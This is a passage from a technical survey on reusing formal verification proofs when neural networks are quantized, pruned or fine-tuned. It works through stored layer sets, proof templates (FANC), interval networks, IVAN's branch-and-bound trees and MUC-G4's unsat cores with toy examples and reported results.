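$$g'_1(I)\subseteq S_1,\qquad g'_{i+1}(S_i)\subseteq S_{i+1}\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n-2,\qquad g'_n(S_{n-1})\subseteq \text{safe outputs}.$$

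This holds because the containment argument applies at each step. Any input is mapped into S₁, from there into S₂, and so on to a safe output. Sₙ is not needed, because the new last layer may produce different outputs as long as they are safe.

Each check involves a single layer and doesn't depend on the others, so the checks can run in parallel, and the total time is that of the slowest. Cheng and Yan also allow some of the sets to be left out. Keeping only S₂ and S₄ from a six-layer network leaves three checks, each across two layers. A template is the extreme case in which one set remains.

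Dropping stored sets makes each check harder but the conditions weaker. If g′₃ maps S₂ into S₃ and g′₄ maps S₃ into S₄, then the two layers together map S₂ into S₄. The converse is false, because g′₃ can produce a value outside S₃ that g′₄ still maps into S₄. Compression can therefore break the proof at any stored set, even when the compressed network still satisfies the property.

The stored sets also need some room. If S₂ is the tightest box around what the original layer makes of S₁, the smallest outward change breaks it. Cheng and Yan rely on the first proof having been loose, and recheck with a more precise method. In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and

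$$n_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\quad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1+x_2),\quad n_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$
$$n_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1+2n_2-n_3).$$

Box propagation bounds n₄ by 12. If both inputs are extended to 1.1, the box bound rises to 12.4 and the old set no longer seems to contain every value of n₄, but an exact solver finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2. If instead the inputs stay the same and the weight of −2 in n₁ becomes −2.1, the box bound is 12.2 while the true maximum is 6. The box bound is loose because it allows n₁ and n₂ to be large at the same time, which no input achieves. The solver can detect this only by considering both layers together, which is an argument for checks that span more than one layer.

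Cheng and Yan's experiment used a one-tenth-scale model vehicle that follows a track by camera, with a network that outputs where to steer next. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, because of the limits of existing verifiers, and fine-tuned the network four times in succession. The stored sets covered all four new versions. Rechecking took 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time in three cases and 37.5% in the fourth, where the original verification had been fast. They split the network into two parts and counted only the time for the slower one, so these figures assume that both parts are checked in parallel. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate also changes a network less than coarse rounding does.

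### Repairing a broken layer

Suppose the new layer maps some points of S₂ outside S₃, while all other layers pass their checks. Cheng and Yan replace S₃ with a larger set S₃′ that contains everything the new layer produces from S₂. They then propagate S₃′ through the new network and compare the result at each layer with the old set. If the result fits inside, say, S₅, the repair is complete, because the rest of the old proof covers everything in S₅.

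If the enlarged set never fits back into the old ones, the verifier has to determine whether the added points are reachable, or whether the remaining layers still map them to safe outputs. In the worst case, the first set fails and no later layer can make up for the difference, so the verifier has to start again from the beginning.

Quantization usually changes all layers at once, so several checks may fail. Repairing the proof then means running ordinary verification from the first failed check onwards. Verification can stop early if the new shape falls inside a set from the old proof.

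### Leaving room for new weights in advance

The methods so far recheck the old sets against the new weights. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) can avoid this recheck for a network that keeps learning while it is in use. The method replaces each weight with an interval, such as −2.1 to −1.9 for a weight of −2, and verifies this *interval network* once. Every network whose weights all lie in the intervals then has the property, so after an update it is enough to check that the new weights are still inside them. When a weight leaves its interval, the method builds a new interval network around the current weights.

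Verifying an interval network is less precise because the verifier must allow for every combination of weights at once. Wei and Liu measure the loss by the share of the input region that the verifier can prove. Their main test used a four-layer network that predicts human motion, updated at each of 100 time steps. Verification from scratch took 11.55 seconds per step and proved 93.7% of the region. They had divided the region into 250 pieces for precision, and reusing that division from one step to the next cut the time to 3.90 seconds. The interval network cut it to 0.43 seconds, and the proved share fell only to 93.1%.

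However, no weight moved by much more than 0.0005 in a step, and the intervals allowed five times that, or 0.0025. In the quantization example from the first section, where the largest weight was 1.27, rounding to int8 moves a weight by up to 0.005, which is outside such an interval. Rounding to int16 moves it by at most 0.00002, which is well inside. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest region of weights they can certify, to leave more room for updates, but their certificate covers average performance on a task, such as accuracy, rather than every input in a region.

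Wei and Liu also treat the case in which only the last layer changes. The shapes at all earlier layers are then still correct, so the verifier can start from the last stored one. Combined with the other two techniques, this cut the time from 11.40 to 0.12 seconds. Some compression also leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Ugare and colleagues prune convolutional networks without changing the convolutional layers, so the shapes stored there remain exact for the pruned network.

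### How much slack rounding requires

For a rounded layer, a short calculation gives the room that a stored set needs. Suppose that compression rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step s, and each bias to the nearest multiple of s_b. Debbas and colleagues describe quantization this way, with powers of two as steps. If no weight falls outside the representable range, none moves by more than s/2, and no bias by more than s_b/2. Let mⱼ be the largest absolute value that input j of the layer takes in the stored set Sᵢ₋₁. The input to each ReLU then moves by at most

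$$\Delta=\frac{s}{2}\sum_j m_j+\frac{s_b}{2}.$$

A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its output also changes by at most Δ. The rounded layer therefore maps Sᵢ₋₁ into Sᵢ whenever the original layer does so with a margin of at least Δ on every side. If the device also rounds each neuron's output to a multiple of s_a, the required margin grows by s_a/2, and values above the device's upper limit need separate treatment.

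In the toy network, the inputs of query A are at most 0.1 and 0.4, and the first layer has no biases, so Δ = 0.25s. Query A has room of 1 on each side of x₃ and 2 above x₄, but none below x₄, where both the query and the template end at −2. Containment failed at this lower bound when the weight changed. The template can drop the bound without affecting the proof, because the ReLU maps all negative values to 0. A then stays inside T for any step s up to 4, which is very coarse for weights of 5.

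Validity is a stricter condition. On T, the inputs to the last layer reach 3.5 and 1, so each score can move by up to 2.25s, or 2.75s if its bias is rounded with the same step. If the correct score falls by 2.75s and its rival rises by the same amount, the margin shrinks by 5.5s. T has a margin of 0.5, so it is certain to stay valid only for steps below about 0.09. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also studies how a bounded change to the weights of one layer affects the margin between two classes.

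The worst case is very pessimistic on wider layers. With 200 inputs between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.01, Δ is 1 even without biases. The actual error only gets that large if every weight is rounded by the full 0.005 and all the rounding errors have the same sign. In practice, most of them cancel. The upper end of a neuron's interval is the sum of its positive weights plus the bias. If 100 weights are positive and their rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed, that end typically moves by about 0.03, and rarely by more than 0.1.

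The formula is therefore most useful before compression, when a developer wants to know which step is safe however the weights round. Once the compressed weights exist, it's better to push the stored box through the new layer and compare the ends directly. This takes one pass through that layer.

When a proof stores a set at every layer, rounding errors don't accumulate, because each check starts from a stored set. A template at layer k has to allow for the combined drift of the first k layers. Methods that bound output differences track this drift through every layer to the output scores.

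### Removed neurons

If pruning removes a whole neuron, a template still fits the layer as long as the network's description keeps that neuron with its output fixed at zero. Containment then requires the template's interval for that neuron to include zero.

In the toy network, with T stored after the ReLU, the interval for h₄ runs from 0 to 1, so it still contains that neuron's value after removal, which is 0. The interval for h₃ runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so no query can match once that neuron is removed. The property can still hold, as it does for query A, where h₃ = h₄ = 0 in the pruned network and the margin is 0.5. Widening the h₃ interval down to 0 doesn't help, because the margin is −0.5 at h₃ = 0 and h₄ = 1. A thinner template with h₃ fixed at 0 and h₄ between 0 and 0.4 works, because the margin there is at least 0.1. In general, removing a neuron that was always on for a template does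 the most damage. Removing a neuron that was off for the entire query changes nothing for that query, because its output was already 0.

Pruning individual weights can make a neuron's output constant without making it zero. Ugare and colleagues leave the biases in place, so a neuron that has lost all its incoming weights outputs its bias if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The stored interval must include that constant. Retraining after pruning changes the remaining weights, and no rounding step limits the size of those changes, so the verifier has to recheck the stored sets directly.

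### Monotonic and non-monotonic verifiers

A verifier is *monotonic* if, whenever a region R₁ lies inside a region R₂, the shape computed from R₁ lies inside the shape computed from R₂. Box propagation is monotonic. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves this by showing that affine steps and ReLUs each preserve the nesting of intervals, so any chain of them does too. The usual term in interval arithmetic is *inclusion isotonic*, as in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024).

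DeepZ is not monotonic, because the slope of its strip depends on the interval. For example, the property ReLU(x) − 0.5x > −0.05 holds for every x, since the left side equals |x|/2. For x between −1 and 1, DeepZ uses a slope of 0.5, so the x terms cancel, the computed range is 0 to 0.5, and the proof succeeds. For x between −0.5 and 1, the slope is 2/3, so the x terms do not cancel. The computed lower bound is −0.083, and the proof fails even though the second interval lies inside the first.

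A valid template T covers every query inside it, even one that the verifier can't prove directly. Once the verifier has shown that every point of T leads to an output with the property, the same is true of every point in any subset of T. Ugare and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the interval from −1 to 1 is a template and a query has the interval from −0.5 to 1, the match proves the query, although DeepZ alone would have failed on it.

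Non-monotonicity does affect the search for templates. With a monotonic verifier, if verification fails on a region, it also fails on every larger one, so a binary search can find the largest provable ε to any accuracy. With DeepZ, a larger ε may succeed where a smaller one failed. Fischer and colleagues therefore call their binary search a best-effort approximation, and Ugare and colleagues try values of the form 1/2ⁱ. They found that an ε slightly below the optimum often gives templates that transfer better between networks.

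If a template fails its recheck on the compressed suffix with boxes, widening it can't make the proof succeed, but shrinking it far enough towards a provable part will, if it has one. With DeepZ, shrinking usually helps, but a smaller template can also fail where a larger one succeeded, so each new size needs its own pass through the suffix.

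## Transferring templates to quantized and pruned networks

Developers usually compress a network more than once. They compare several number formats or prune in small steps until accuracy drops, and they may repeat the process if the incoming data shifts after deployment. Ugare and colleagues designed their transfer algorithm, FANC, for this situation. Each version of a network has its own 729 patch queries per MNIST image, but all versions can share a few templates made on the original network.

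FANC transfers only candidate templates, which are boxes at layer k that are likely to be valid for the compressed network too. It rechecks every box on the compressed suffix before using it, so no guarantee carries over from the old proof.

### One template per square of the image

In their main experiments, Sprecher and colleagues built each template from an L∞ attack on the whole image. FANC instead divides the image into squares of κ×κ pixels and builds one template per square. The region for each square lets the pixels inside it change by up to ε and keeps the rest of the image fixed. As in the earlier method, FANC searches for the largest provable ε on the original network and stores the box around the resulting shape at layer k. If κ is the full width of the image, FANC builds a single template from the whole image.

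When fewer pixels can change, the verifier can usually prove a larger ε, which is useful against attacks that change a few pixels drastically. But the main reason for making several templates is that compression may invalidate some of them, and the others can then be used instead.

Ugare and colleagues chose κ and k by trying out values on a few images, using the original network and random sets of three pixels. They then kept the same values for every attack and every compressed version:

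| Network | Layers | Neurons | κ | Templates per image | Layer k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 7 linear | 1,400 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2 convolutional, 4 linear | 2,456 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 7 linear | 1,400 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional, 4 linear | 8,960 | 32 | 1 | 3 |

### How far apart two networks are

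FANC requires the compressed network to have the same layers as the original, with the same number of neurons in each. It works best if the neuron values also stay close to the original ones, which Ugare and colleagues measure on a sample S of images. Let Pₖ(X) and P′ₖ(X) be the values at layer k that the original and the compressed network compute for an image X. The distance between the networks is

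$$c=\max_{X\in S,\ k}\ \frac{\lVert P_k(X)-P'_k(X)\rVert}{\lVert P_k(X)\rVert},$$

where the double bars stand for the largest absolute value among the neurons. So c is the largest relative change at any layer, for any image in the sample.

In the toy network, the image (0.05, 0.35) gives x₃ = 2 and x₄ = −1.5. If compression changes the weight −5 to −6, x₄ becomes −1.85. The largest change is 0.35 and the largest original value is 2, so the relative change at this layer is 0.175. But at the input (0, 0.4), a corner of query A, x₃ is again 2 and x₄ goes from −2 to −2.4, so the relative change is 0.2, larger than for the image.

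The quantity c is only a heuristic. It is measured on sample images and doesn't bound the changes for other inputs in a query. It also compares every change with the largest value in the layer, whereas a template has separate limits for each neuron. In a layer whose largest value is 10, a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to c, but it can push a query out of a template if the neuron's limit was only 0.05 away. FANC's soundness doesn't depend on c, which helps predict, with very little computation, whether running FANC is worthwhile.

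### Widening the templates

When a query's shape does not fit inside a template, it usually sticks out along only a few neurons. FANC therefore adjusts each template to the compressed network. It runs the unaltered image X through the compressed prefix, an ordinary forward pass that takes far less computation than propagating a zonotope. It then draws a small box around the resulting point, extending a distance d in both directions along every neuron, and replaces the template with the smallest box that contains both the old template and this small box.

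In the toy example, the template T allows x₃ from 0.5 to 3.5 and x₄ from −2 to 1. Query A does not fit in T because x₄ now reaches −2.4. In the compressed network, the image is at (2, −1.85). With d = 0.6, the small box around it runs from 1.4 to 2.6 for x₃, which is already inside T, and from −2.45 to −1.25 for x₄. Widening T to include this box only lowers the x₄ limit to −2.45, which is enough for query A to fit. With d = 0.5, the limit would be −2.35 and A would still not fit. Ugare and colleagues do not report which d they used.

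Widening helps only with containment. It does not account for the new suffix, and it never shrinks a template that the new suffix has made invalid. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that the best templates for a similar network can be much larger or much smaller than those for the original. Adapting old templates perfectly may therefore be as hard as finding new ones, so FANC uses an adjustment that takes little computation and often works.

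### Rechecking and verifying

For each compressed network, FANC goes through these steps:

1. It widens every template.
2. It pushes every widened template through the compressed suffix and discards those from which the verifier cannot prove the property.
3. It matches each query against the remaining templates at layer k, and falls back on ordinary verification if none contains the query's shape.

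As soon as FANC meets a query that it cannot prove, it stops work on the image and returns "unknown".

The recheck in step 2 takes little compute compared with the queries. On the fully connected MNIST network, each of the 16 templates passes through five of the seven layers. If all layers take equally long, this is about as much work as 11 complete queries, compared with the 729 queries in one patch attack. The recheck's actual share of the work is somewhat higher, because a box over 200 neurons starts with many more noise symbols than a patch query.

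### Results on quantized networks

Ugare and colleagues trained all four networks to be robust to patches, then quantized each to float16, int16 and int8. They ran FANC on 25 random images per dataset and used DeepZ both as the baseline and as the verifier inside FANC. The attacks were 2×2 patches, random sets of three pixels, sets of three pixels from the centre, rotation by up to 5 degrees either way, and brightness. They tested rotation and brightness only on MNIST, because there were no CIFAR-10 networks robust to rotation and the brightness attack applies only to greyscale images.

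The median speedup was 1.55 times. For patches, the results were as follows:

| Network | Format | c | Coverage | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | float16 | 0.0000002 | 99% | 2.25 |
| | int16 | 0.000002 | 99% | 2.24 |
| | int8 | 0.038 | 91% | 2.63 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | float16 | 0.0000024 | 71% | 1.41 |
| | int16 | 0.000012 | 70% | 1.40 |
| | int8 | 0.116 | 68% | 1.34 |
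| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | float16 | 0.0023 | 88% | 1.64 |
| | int16 | 0.078 | 86% | 1.47 |
| | int8 | 0.23 | 54% | 1.13 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | float16 | 0.000079 | 59% | 1.41 |
| | int16 | 0.00074 | 53% | 1.39 |
| | int8 | 0.036 | 46% | 1.28 |

The 99% coverage on the fully connected MNIST network is impressive because 153 of the 729 patch positions span two or more squares. For those positions, no template comes from a region in which all four of the patch's pixels vary. Nearly all of these queries must have matched a template anyway, which is another case of proof subsumption, this time across two networks.

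Most of the missed matches on the convolutional networks seem to have little to do with compression. The float16 version of the convolutional MNIST network is almost identical to the original, yet the templates missed 29% of its patch queries, and only slightly more, 32%, with int8. The lowest coverage in all the experiments, 41%, was also on a convolutional network, for rotation with int16. The coarser int8 version of that network reached 52% on the same attack. Only the fully connected CIFAR-10 network lost much coverage to quantization, dropping from 88% to 54% for patches.

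The large speedups came almost entirely from the fully connected MNIST network. It accounted for 15 of the 48 combinations of network, format and attack, and its speedups ranged from 1.57 to 4.13, with a median of 2.63. The other 33 combinations had a median speedup of 1.41, and reached 2 only for the brightness attack on the convolutional MNIST network. On the largest network, the convolutional one for CIFAR-10, no speedup exceeded 1.41.

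The largest speedup was 4.13, for the brightness attack with float16, where the time per image fell from 38.1 to 9.2 seconds. A match at layer 2 skips five of seven layers, so if all layers took equally long, 99% coverage would give a speedup of at most 3.4. The later layers probably take longer, because they have more noise symbols to process.

However, a high coverage rate doesn't guarantee a speedup. On the int8 version of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the templates covered 64% of the random three-pixel queries, which should give a speedup of about 1.6 under the equal-layers assumption, but FANC took 70.3 seconds per image, the same as the baseline. One possible reason is that the unmatched queries were the slow ones, since a loose shape is both harder to fit into a template and slower to propagate. On the fully connected MNIST network, int8 had lower patch coverage than float16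 but a larger speedup, so other factors must also affect the running time.

### Counting the time to make the templates

These speedups exclude the time spent making the templates, which was about 7 seconds for the convolutional MNIST network and 11 for the fully connected one. It was 26 seconds for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network and 32 for the convolutional one. The templates also speed up verification of the original network, which has to be verified anyway. Ugare and colleagues therefore computed a second speedup that covers making the templates and verifying both the original network and one compressed version.

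This speedup ranges from 0.99 to 2.35 across the 48 combinations, with a median of about 1.3. The one case below 1 is again the int8 version of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network under the random three-pixel attack. The brightness result of 4.13 falls to 2.27.

Templates save more time when they are reused on more compressed versions, because they only have to be made once. On the float16 version of the fully connected MNIST network, random three-pixel queries took 41.4 seconds per image without templates and 13.7 with them. Making the templates took almost as long as using them once. If ten compressed versions all behaved like this one, the total per image would fall from 414 to 148 seconds, including the time to make the templates, a speedup of 2.8. The tool is therefore much more useful to a developer comparing ten versions than to one who has already settled on int8.

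### Pruning in steps

The pruning experiment comes closer to that use. Ugare and colleagues made templates on the unpruned network and used them for it and for nine versions with 10% to 90% of the smallest weights removed. They ran only the patch attack, on 10 images per dataset. The median speedup was 1.48 and the largest 2.8. A selection of the results, where 0% is the original network:

| Weights removed | Fully connected MNIST: c | Speedup | Convolutional MNIST: c | Speedup | Fully connected CIFAR-10: speedup | Convolutional CIFAR-10: speedup |
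|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.80 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 30% | 0.027 | 2.75 | 0.009 | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 2.78 | 0.086 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

On the fully connected MNIST network, pruning up to 60% of the weights did not change the speedup, but pruning 70% almost eliminated it. The time with templates rose from 10.6 to 26.3 seconds per image, while the baseline stayed at about 29. Having 16 templates evidently did not prevent this. They all come from the same image and sit at the same layer, so a change that shifts that layer far enough can make them all unusable at once. Ugare and colleagues do not report coverage or validity for the pruned networks, so it isn't clear whether the queries no longer fitted into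 the templates or the templates were no longer valid.

The distance c helps predict FANC's speedup, but only when comparing versions of the same network. Ugare and colleagues suggest that if FANC doubles the speed on a version with c = 0.1, it will probably do at least as well on a version of the same network with a smaller c. The results here agree with that. But both MNIST networks have c = 0.16 at 70% pruning, and only the convolutional one kept its full speedup. A safe value of c also doesn't show how close the sudden drop is.

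The results on the two CIFAR-10 networks have different explanations. On the fully connected one, the speedup fell steadily from 1.87 to 1.16 because ordinary verification became faster, dropping from 81 seconds on the original network to 49 at 90% pruning. Verification with templates took between 41 and 45 seconds at every pruning level, so there was less time left to save.

On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the template sits at layer 3, among the convolutional layers that pruning left unchanged, so pruning could affect only the template's validity. This makes the steady 1.4 less surprising and suggests placing templates in the early layers whenever compression leaves those layers unchanged.

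With the time to make the templates included, the speedup over all ten networks was 1.73 for the fully connected MNIST network, 1.46 for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network and 1.36 for both convolutional networks. If a developer had stopped pruning the fully connected MNIST network at 60%, the speedup over the seven networks up to that point would have been 2.4.

### Why templates fail on almost identical networks

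Ugare and colleagues also counted how many widened templates passed the recheck in step 2:

| Network | float16 | int16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 54% | 54% | 28% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 48% | 48% | 47% |

They had expected lower shares for int8, because it changes the weights most, but found them only on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, which also has the largest c. The format made practically no difference on the other three networks. A quarter of the templates failed with float16 on the fully connected MNIST network, even though no neuron value in the sample moved by more than two ten-millionths of the largest value in its layer. Rounding can't plausibly account for that, so most of these templates would probably fail on the original network too.

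One likely cause is that FANC stores a larger region than the one it verified. It finds an ε for which the zonotope proof succeeds from input to output, then stores the box around the zonotope at layer k. The published algorithm omits the step from the single-network method that shrinks this box until the proof succeeds again. Ugare and colleagues call their templates valid for the original network "by construction". This is true if the verifier itself uses boxes, as in their toy example, but their experiments used zonotopes.

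The other possible cause is widening, which makes every neuron's interval at least 2d wide. A neuron that hardly reacts to the pixels in one square has a very narrow interval in that square's template, and widening stretches it even if compression hasn't changed the neuron's value. Over 200 neurons, these small additions could be enough to break a proof that only just succeeded. The effect would be about the same for float16 and int8, which fits the measurements.

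Both explanations are inferences from the algorithm. They would also explain why an ε slightly below the largest provable one often gave more reusable templates, since a smaller region leaves room for the additional points. Counting the valid templates on the original network, before and after widening, would distinguish the two causes, but Ugare and colleagues do not report these counts. If the box is the cause, the remedy is simple, because the shrinking step needs to run only once per template, on the original network.

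These shares can't be combined with the coverage rates, because the two must come from different samples or different ways of counting. The convolutional CIFAR-10 network has one template per image, and 48% of its templates were valid with float16, but the reported coverage for random three-pixel queries on that network is 69%. If both figures used the same images, weighted equally, coverage could not exceed 48%.

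### What widening and additional templates contribute

Ugare and colleagues switched off parts of FANC to see what each one adds. Without widening, the overall speedup fell from 1.5x to 1.26x, so the better containment from widening outweighs any loss of validity.

To measure the value of multiple templates, Ugare and colleagues compared FANC with an otherwise identical version that builds one template from the whole image, as Sprecher and colleagues do. Multiple templates made verification 1.04 to 1.27 times faster on average, depending on the attack and the type of compression. The gain was greatest for int8. On the int8 version of the fully connected MNIST network, 16 templates raised coverage of random three-pixel queries from 73% to 98% and made verification 1.64 times faster. For the brightness attack on the same network, a single template already covered 99%, so the others added nothing.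 On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, smaller squares reduced average coverage from 49% with one template to 44% or 45% with more, so they kept a single template there.

Sprecher and colleagues measured slower patch verification with additional templates. That is consistent with this comparison, because their measurement included the time to build the templates, which this comparison leaves out. In the best int8 case, the 16 templates save roughly 7 seconds per image on each compressed network and take 11 seconds to build. Even if a single template took no time to build, the 16 templates would save time overall with two or more compressed networks.

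### Where FANC does not help

FANC doesn't speed up verification against L∞ attacks, because they produce only one query per image. Making one template typically takes 5 to 10 runs of the verifier, and each match saves less than one run, so the template would have to match in more than 5 to 10 compressed networks to save time overall.

All four networks had the same kind of robust training, so the experiments provide little evidence about other kinds. On ordinary networks, DeepZ usually finds no proof to transfer. Because FANC requires identical layers, it can't be used with compression that merges layers or replaces them with different ones. Its certificates also don't cover networks running on a device that computes in integers.

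The figures for compressed networks still appear to come from the original experiments. Das and colleagues tested templates far more widely, but only on uncompressed networks. Later work on compression has mostly used complete verifiers and a different kind of proof object.

### Reusing a tree of cases instead of a region

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool from part of the same group that avoids several of FANC's limits. IVAN works with complete verifiers that use *branch and bound*. Such a verifier first tries to bound the output over the whole input region. If the bound is too loose, it picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and bounds the output in each. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case or found a counterexample. The finished proof is a tree of splits whose leaves are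 the cases the verifier settled.

IVAN stores this tree and begins the proof for the compressed network at the leaves, which avoids repeating the failed attempts higher up. It also removes splits that hardly improved the bounds in the old proof and gives priority to neurons whose splits helped most. In a small worked example, verification takes nine bounding steps from scratch, five from the leaves, and three from the trimmed tree.

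Unlike a template, such a tree can't become invalid when the weights change. A neuron is either on or off whatever the weights are, so the leaves still cover every input in the region, and the verifier only has to compute new bounds for them. If a bound is no longer good enough, the verifier splits that leaf further, so a poorly suited tree slows the proof but doesn't prevent it.

Unlike FANC, IVAN doesn't need many queries per image to make up for the time spent creating a template, so it also works for L∞ queries, where FANC brings no gain. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues tested it on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, one of which was trained in the ordinary way. Speedups across the networks ranged from 1.87x to 4.43x with int16 and from 1.25x to 2.02x with int8. The gains were largest on hard queries. In the most extreme case, the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds because trimming cut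 a tree from 345 nodes to 28.

With int8, a coarse quantization, reusing the old tree unchanged gave speedups of only 0.75x to 1.27x, so it made verification slower on one network. Building a new tree using only the record of which splits had helped in the old proof generally worked better, with speedups of 1.13x to 1.64x.

IVAN also helps less as the weight changes grow. When Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was 1.29 to 1.97 times faster than verification from scratch. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks. These figures can't be compared directly with FANC's, because the baseline here is a complete verifier.

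*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the splits in an old branch-and-bound proof. *MUC-G4* applies its stored contradictions even to networks that pruning has changed structurally.

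## Reusing the contradictions found in the original network

IVAN keeps the tree of cases from an old proof but computes new bounds for every leaf. *MUC-G4*, by Jingyang Li and Guoqiang Li, also keeps the reason each case contained no counterexample and tests whether that reason still applies to the compressed network.

A complete verifier closes a case when the on/off states it has fixed, the network's equations and the assumption that the property fails contradict each other. Often only some of the fixed states are needed for the contradiction. Those states form an *unsat core*, and the core is *minimal* if dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. (Strictly, the core also includes the equations and the failed property, but these are the same in every case, so it is enough to store the states.)

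### Two contradictions for eight cases

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and three hidden neurons, which receive

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2,\qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5,\qquad z_3 = x_1 - x_2$$

and output h₁, h₂ and h₃ after the ReLU. The margin is h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + 0.1, and the property is that it stays positive. All three neurons are unstable, so there are eight combinations of on and off.

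If all three neurons are off, the margin is 0.1 and there is no counterexample. The margin is at least 0.1 whenever neuron 2 is off, whatever the states of neurons 1 and 3, because h₁ and h₃ are never negative. The core is therefore just "2 off", which rules out four of the eight combinations.

If neuron 2 is on, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so h₁ is at least x₁ + x₂, and the margin is at least 0.6. The core "2 on" therefore rules out the other four combinations.

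A core of k states rules out one in every 2ᵏ combinations. With 20 unstable neurons there are about a million combinations, so a core of three states rules out 131,072 of them.

### When a core needs no recheck

On an unchanged network, a core remains valid for any narrower query. If no input in a region has a certain on/off pattern and violates the property, no input in any part of that region does either. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues prove this in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) and use it in the verifier Marabou. Their method also uses cores that match only partly. If "1 on, 2 off, 3 on" is a core and the verifier has already fixed neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, neuron 3 must be off.

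One test searched for the largest ε at which an MNIST image is robust. Cores found at ε = 0.1 remain valid at 0.05, but not the other way round. Reuse cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds, although the roughly 107 cores the verifier recorded per image affected the search only about eight times. In another test, the verifier split difficult input regions in half and passed the cores on to both halves, which cut the time from 84 to 44 seconds.

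Compression changes the equations behind the contradiction rather than narrowing the query, so every core needs rechecking on the compressed network. Once a core passes, the theorem of Elsaleh and colleagues applies, so the core also covers narrower queries on that network.

### How MUC-G4 encodes the two networks

*MUC-G4* describes each network by a formula with a variable for each neuron's input and another for its output. The formula contains the limits on the inputs, the affine equations, an on/off choice for each ReLU and the assumption that the property fails, so any solution is a counterexample to the property. A SAT solver chooses the on/off states, and a linear programming (LP) solver checks whether the remaining constraints have a solution.

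The formula for the compressed network uses the same variables as the formula for the original. Quantization only changes the numbers in the affine equations. For pruning, the formula multiplies each weight by 1 − p, where p is 1 for a deleted connection and 0 otherwise. Deleting a neuron means deleting all its connections, so its variables stay in the formula and the cores from the original network can still refer to them.

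To avoid splitting on every unstable neuron, MUC-G4 replaces the exact ReLU with a triangle. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output h only has to satisfy

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

In the example, z₂ lies between −2.5 and 1.5. At the input (0, 0), z₂ is −0.5, and the triangle allows h₂ to be as high as 0.75. The margin could then be −0.65, although the real network has h₂ = 0 and a margin of 0.1. MUC-G4 has to split neurons to exclude such false counterexamples.

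MUC-G4 ranks neurons by |u + l| / (u + |l|), which is 0 when the interval [l, u] is centred on zero. It splits the lowest-scoring neurons first, on the assumption that this helps most. Here neurons 1 and 3 score 0 and neuron 2 scores 0.25, so the search would split 1 and 3 first, which doesn't help. Without cores, it would go through all eight combinations. But MUC-G4 extracts a minimal core as soon as it closes a case and skips every later case that contains that core, so it would stop after two cases.

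Cores from the relaxed problem are sound because the triangle contains every point of the exact ReLU, so if the relaxed problem has no counterexample, the exact one has none either. But a core may not be minimal for the exact problem. If the property holds, the exact formula has no solution even before any neuron is fixed, so its minimal core contains no states and is useless as a guide. The stored states are informative because they come from the relaxed problem.

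### Rechecking and searching again

If the original network satisfied the property, MUC-G4 verifies the compressed one as follows:

1. It solves any cases that the original run left undecided.
2. For each stored core, it fixes only the states in that core and checks whether the compressed network's constraints still contradict each other.
3. If they don't, it searches the cases that contain the core, splitting more neurons where necessary.

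The cores and undecided cases together cover every combination of states. As with IVAN's trees, changing the weights can't leave any combination uncovered. If the original network had a counterexample, MUC-G4 first looks for another one with the same on/off pattern, then tries the undecided cases, nearest first, and finally the old cores.

Suppose pruning removes the connection from neuron 1 to the output in the example, so that the margin becomes −h₂ + h₃ + 0.1. The core "2 off" still holds, but the core "2 on" fails. The search then finds a real counterexample at the input (1, 1), where h₂ is 1.5, h₃ is 0 and the margin is −1.4.

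Yet two of the four cases covered by the failed core are still impossible. Neuron 1 is off only if x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, and neuron 2 is on only if x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, so the longer core "1 off, 2 on" would have remained valid after pruning. Minimal cores rule out more cases, but approximation invalidates them more easily because they leave out states that might have preserved the contradiction.

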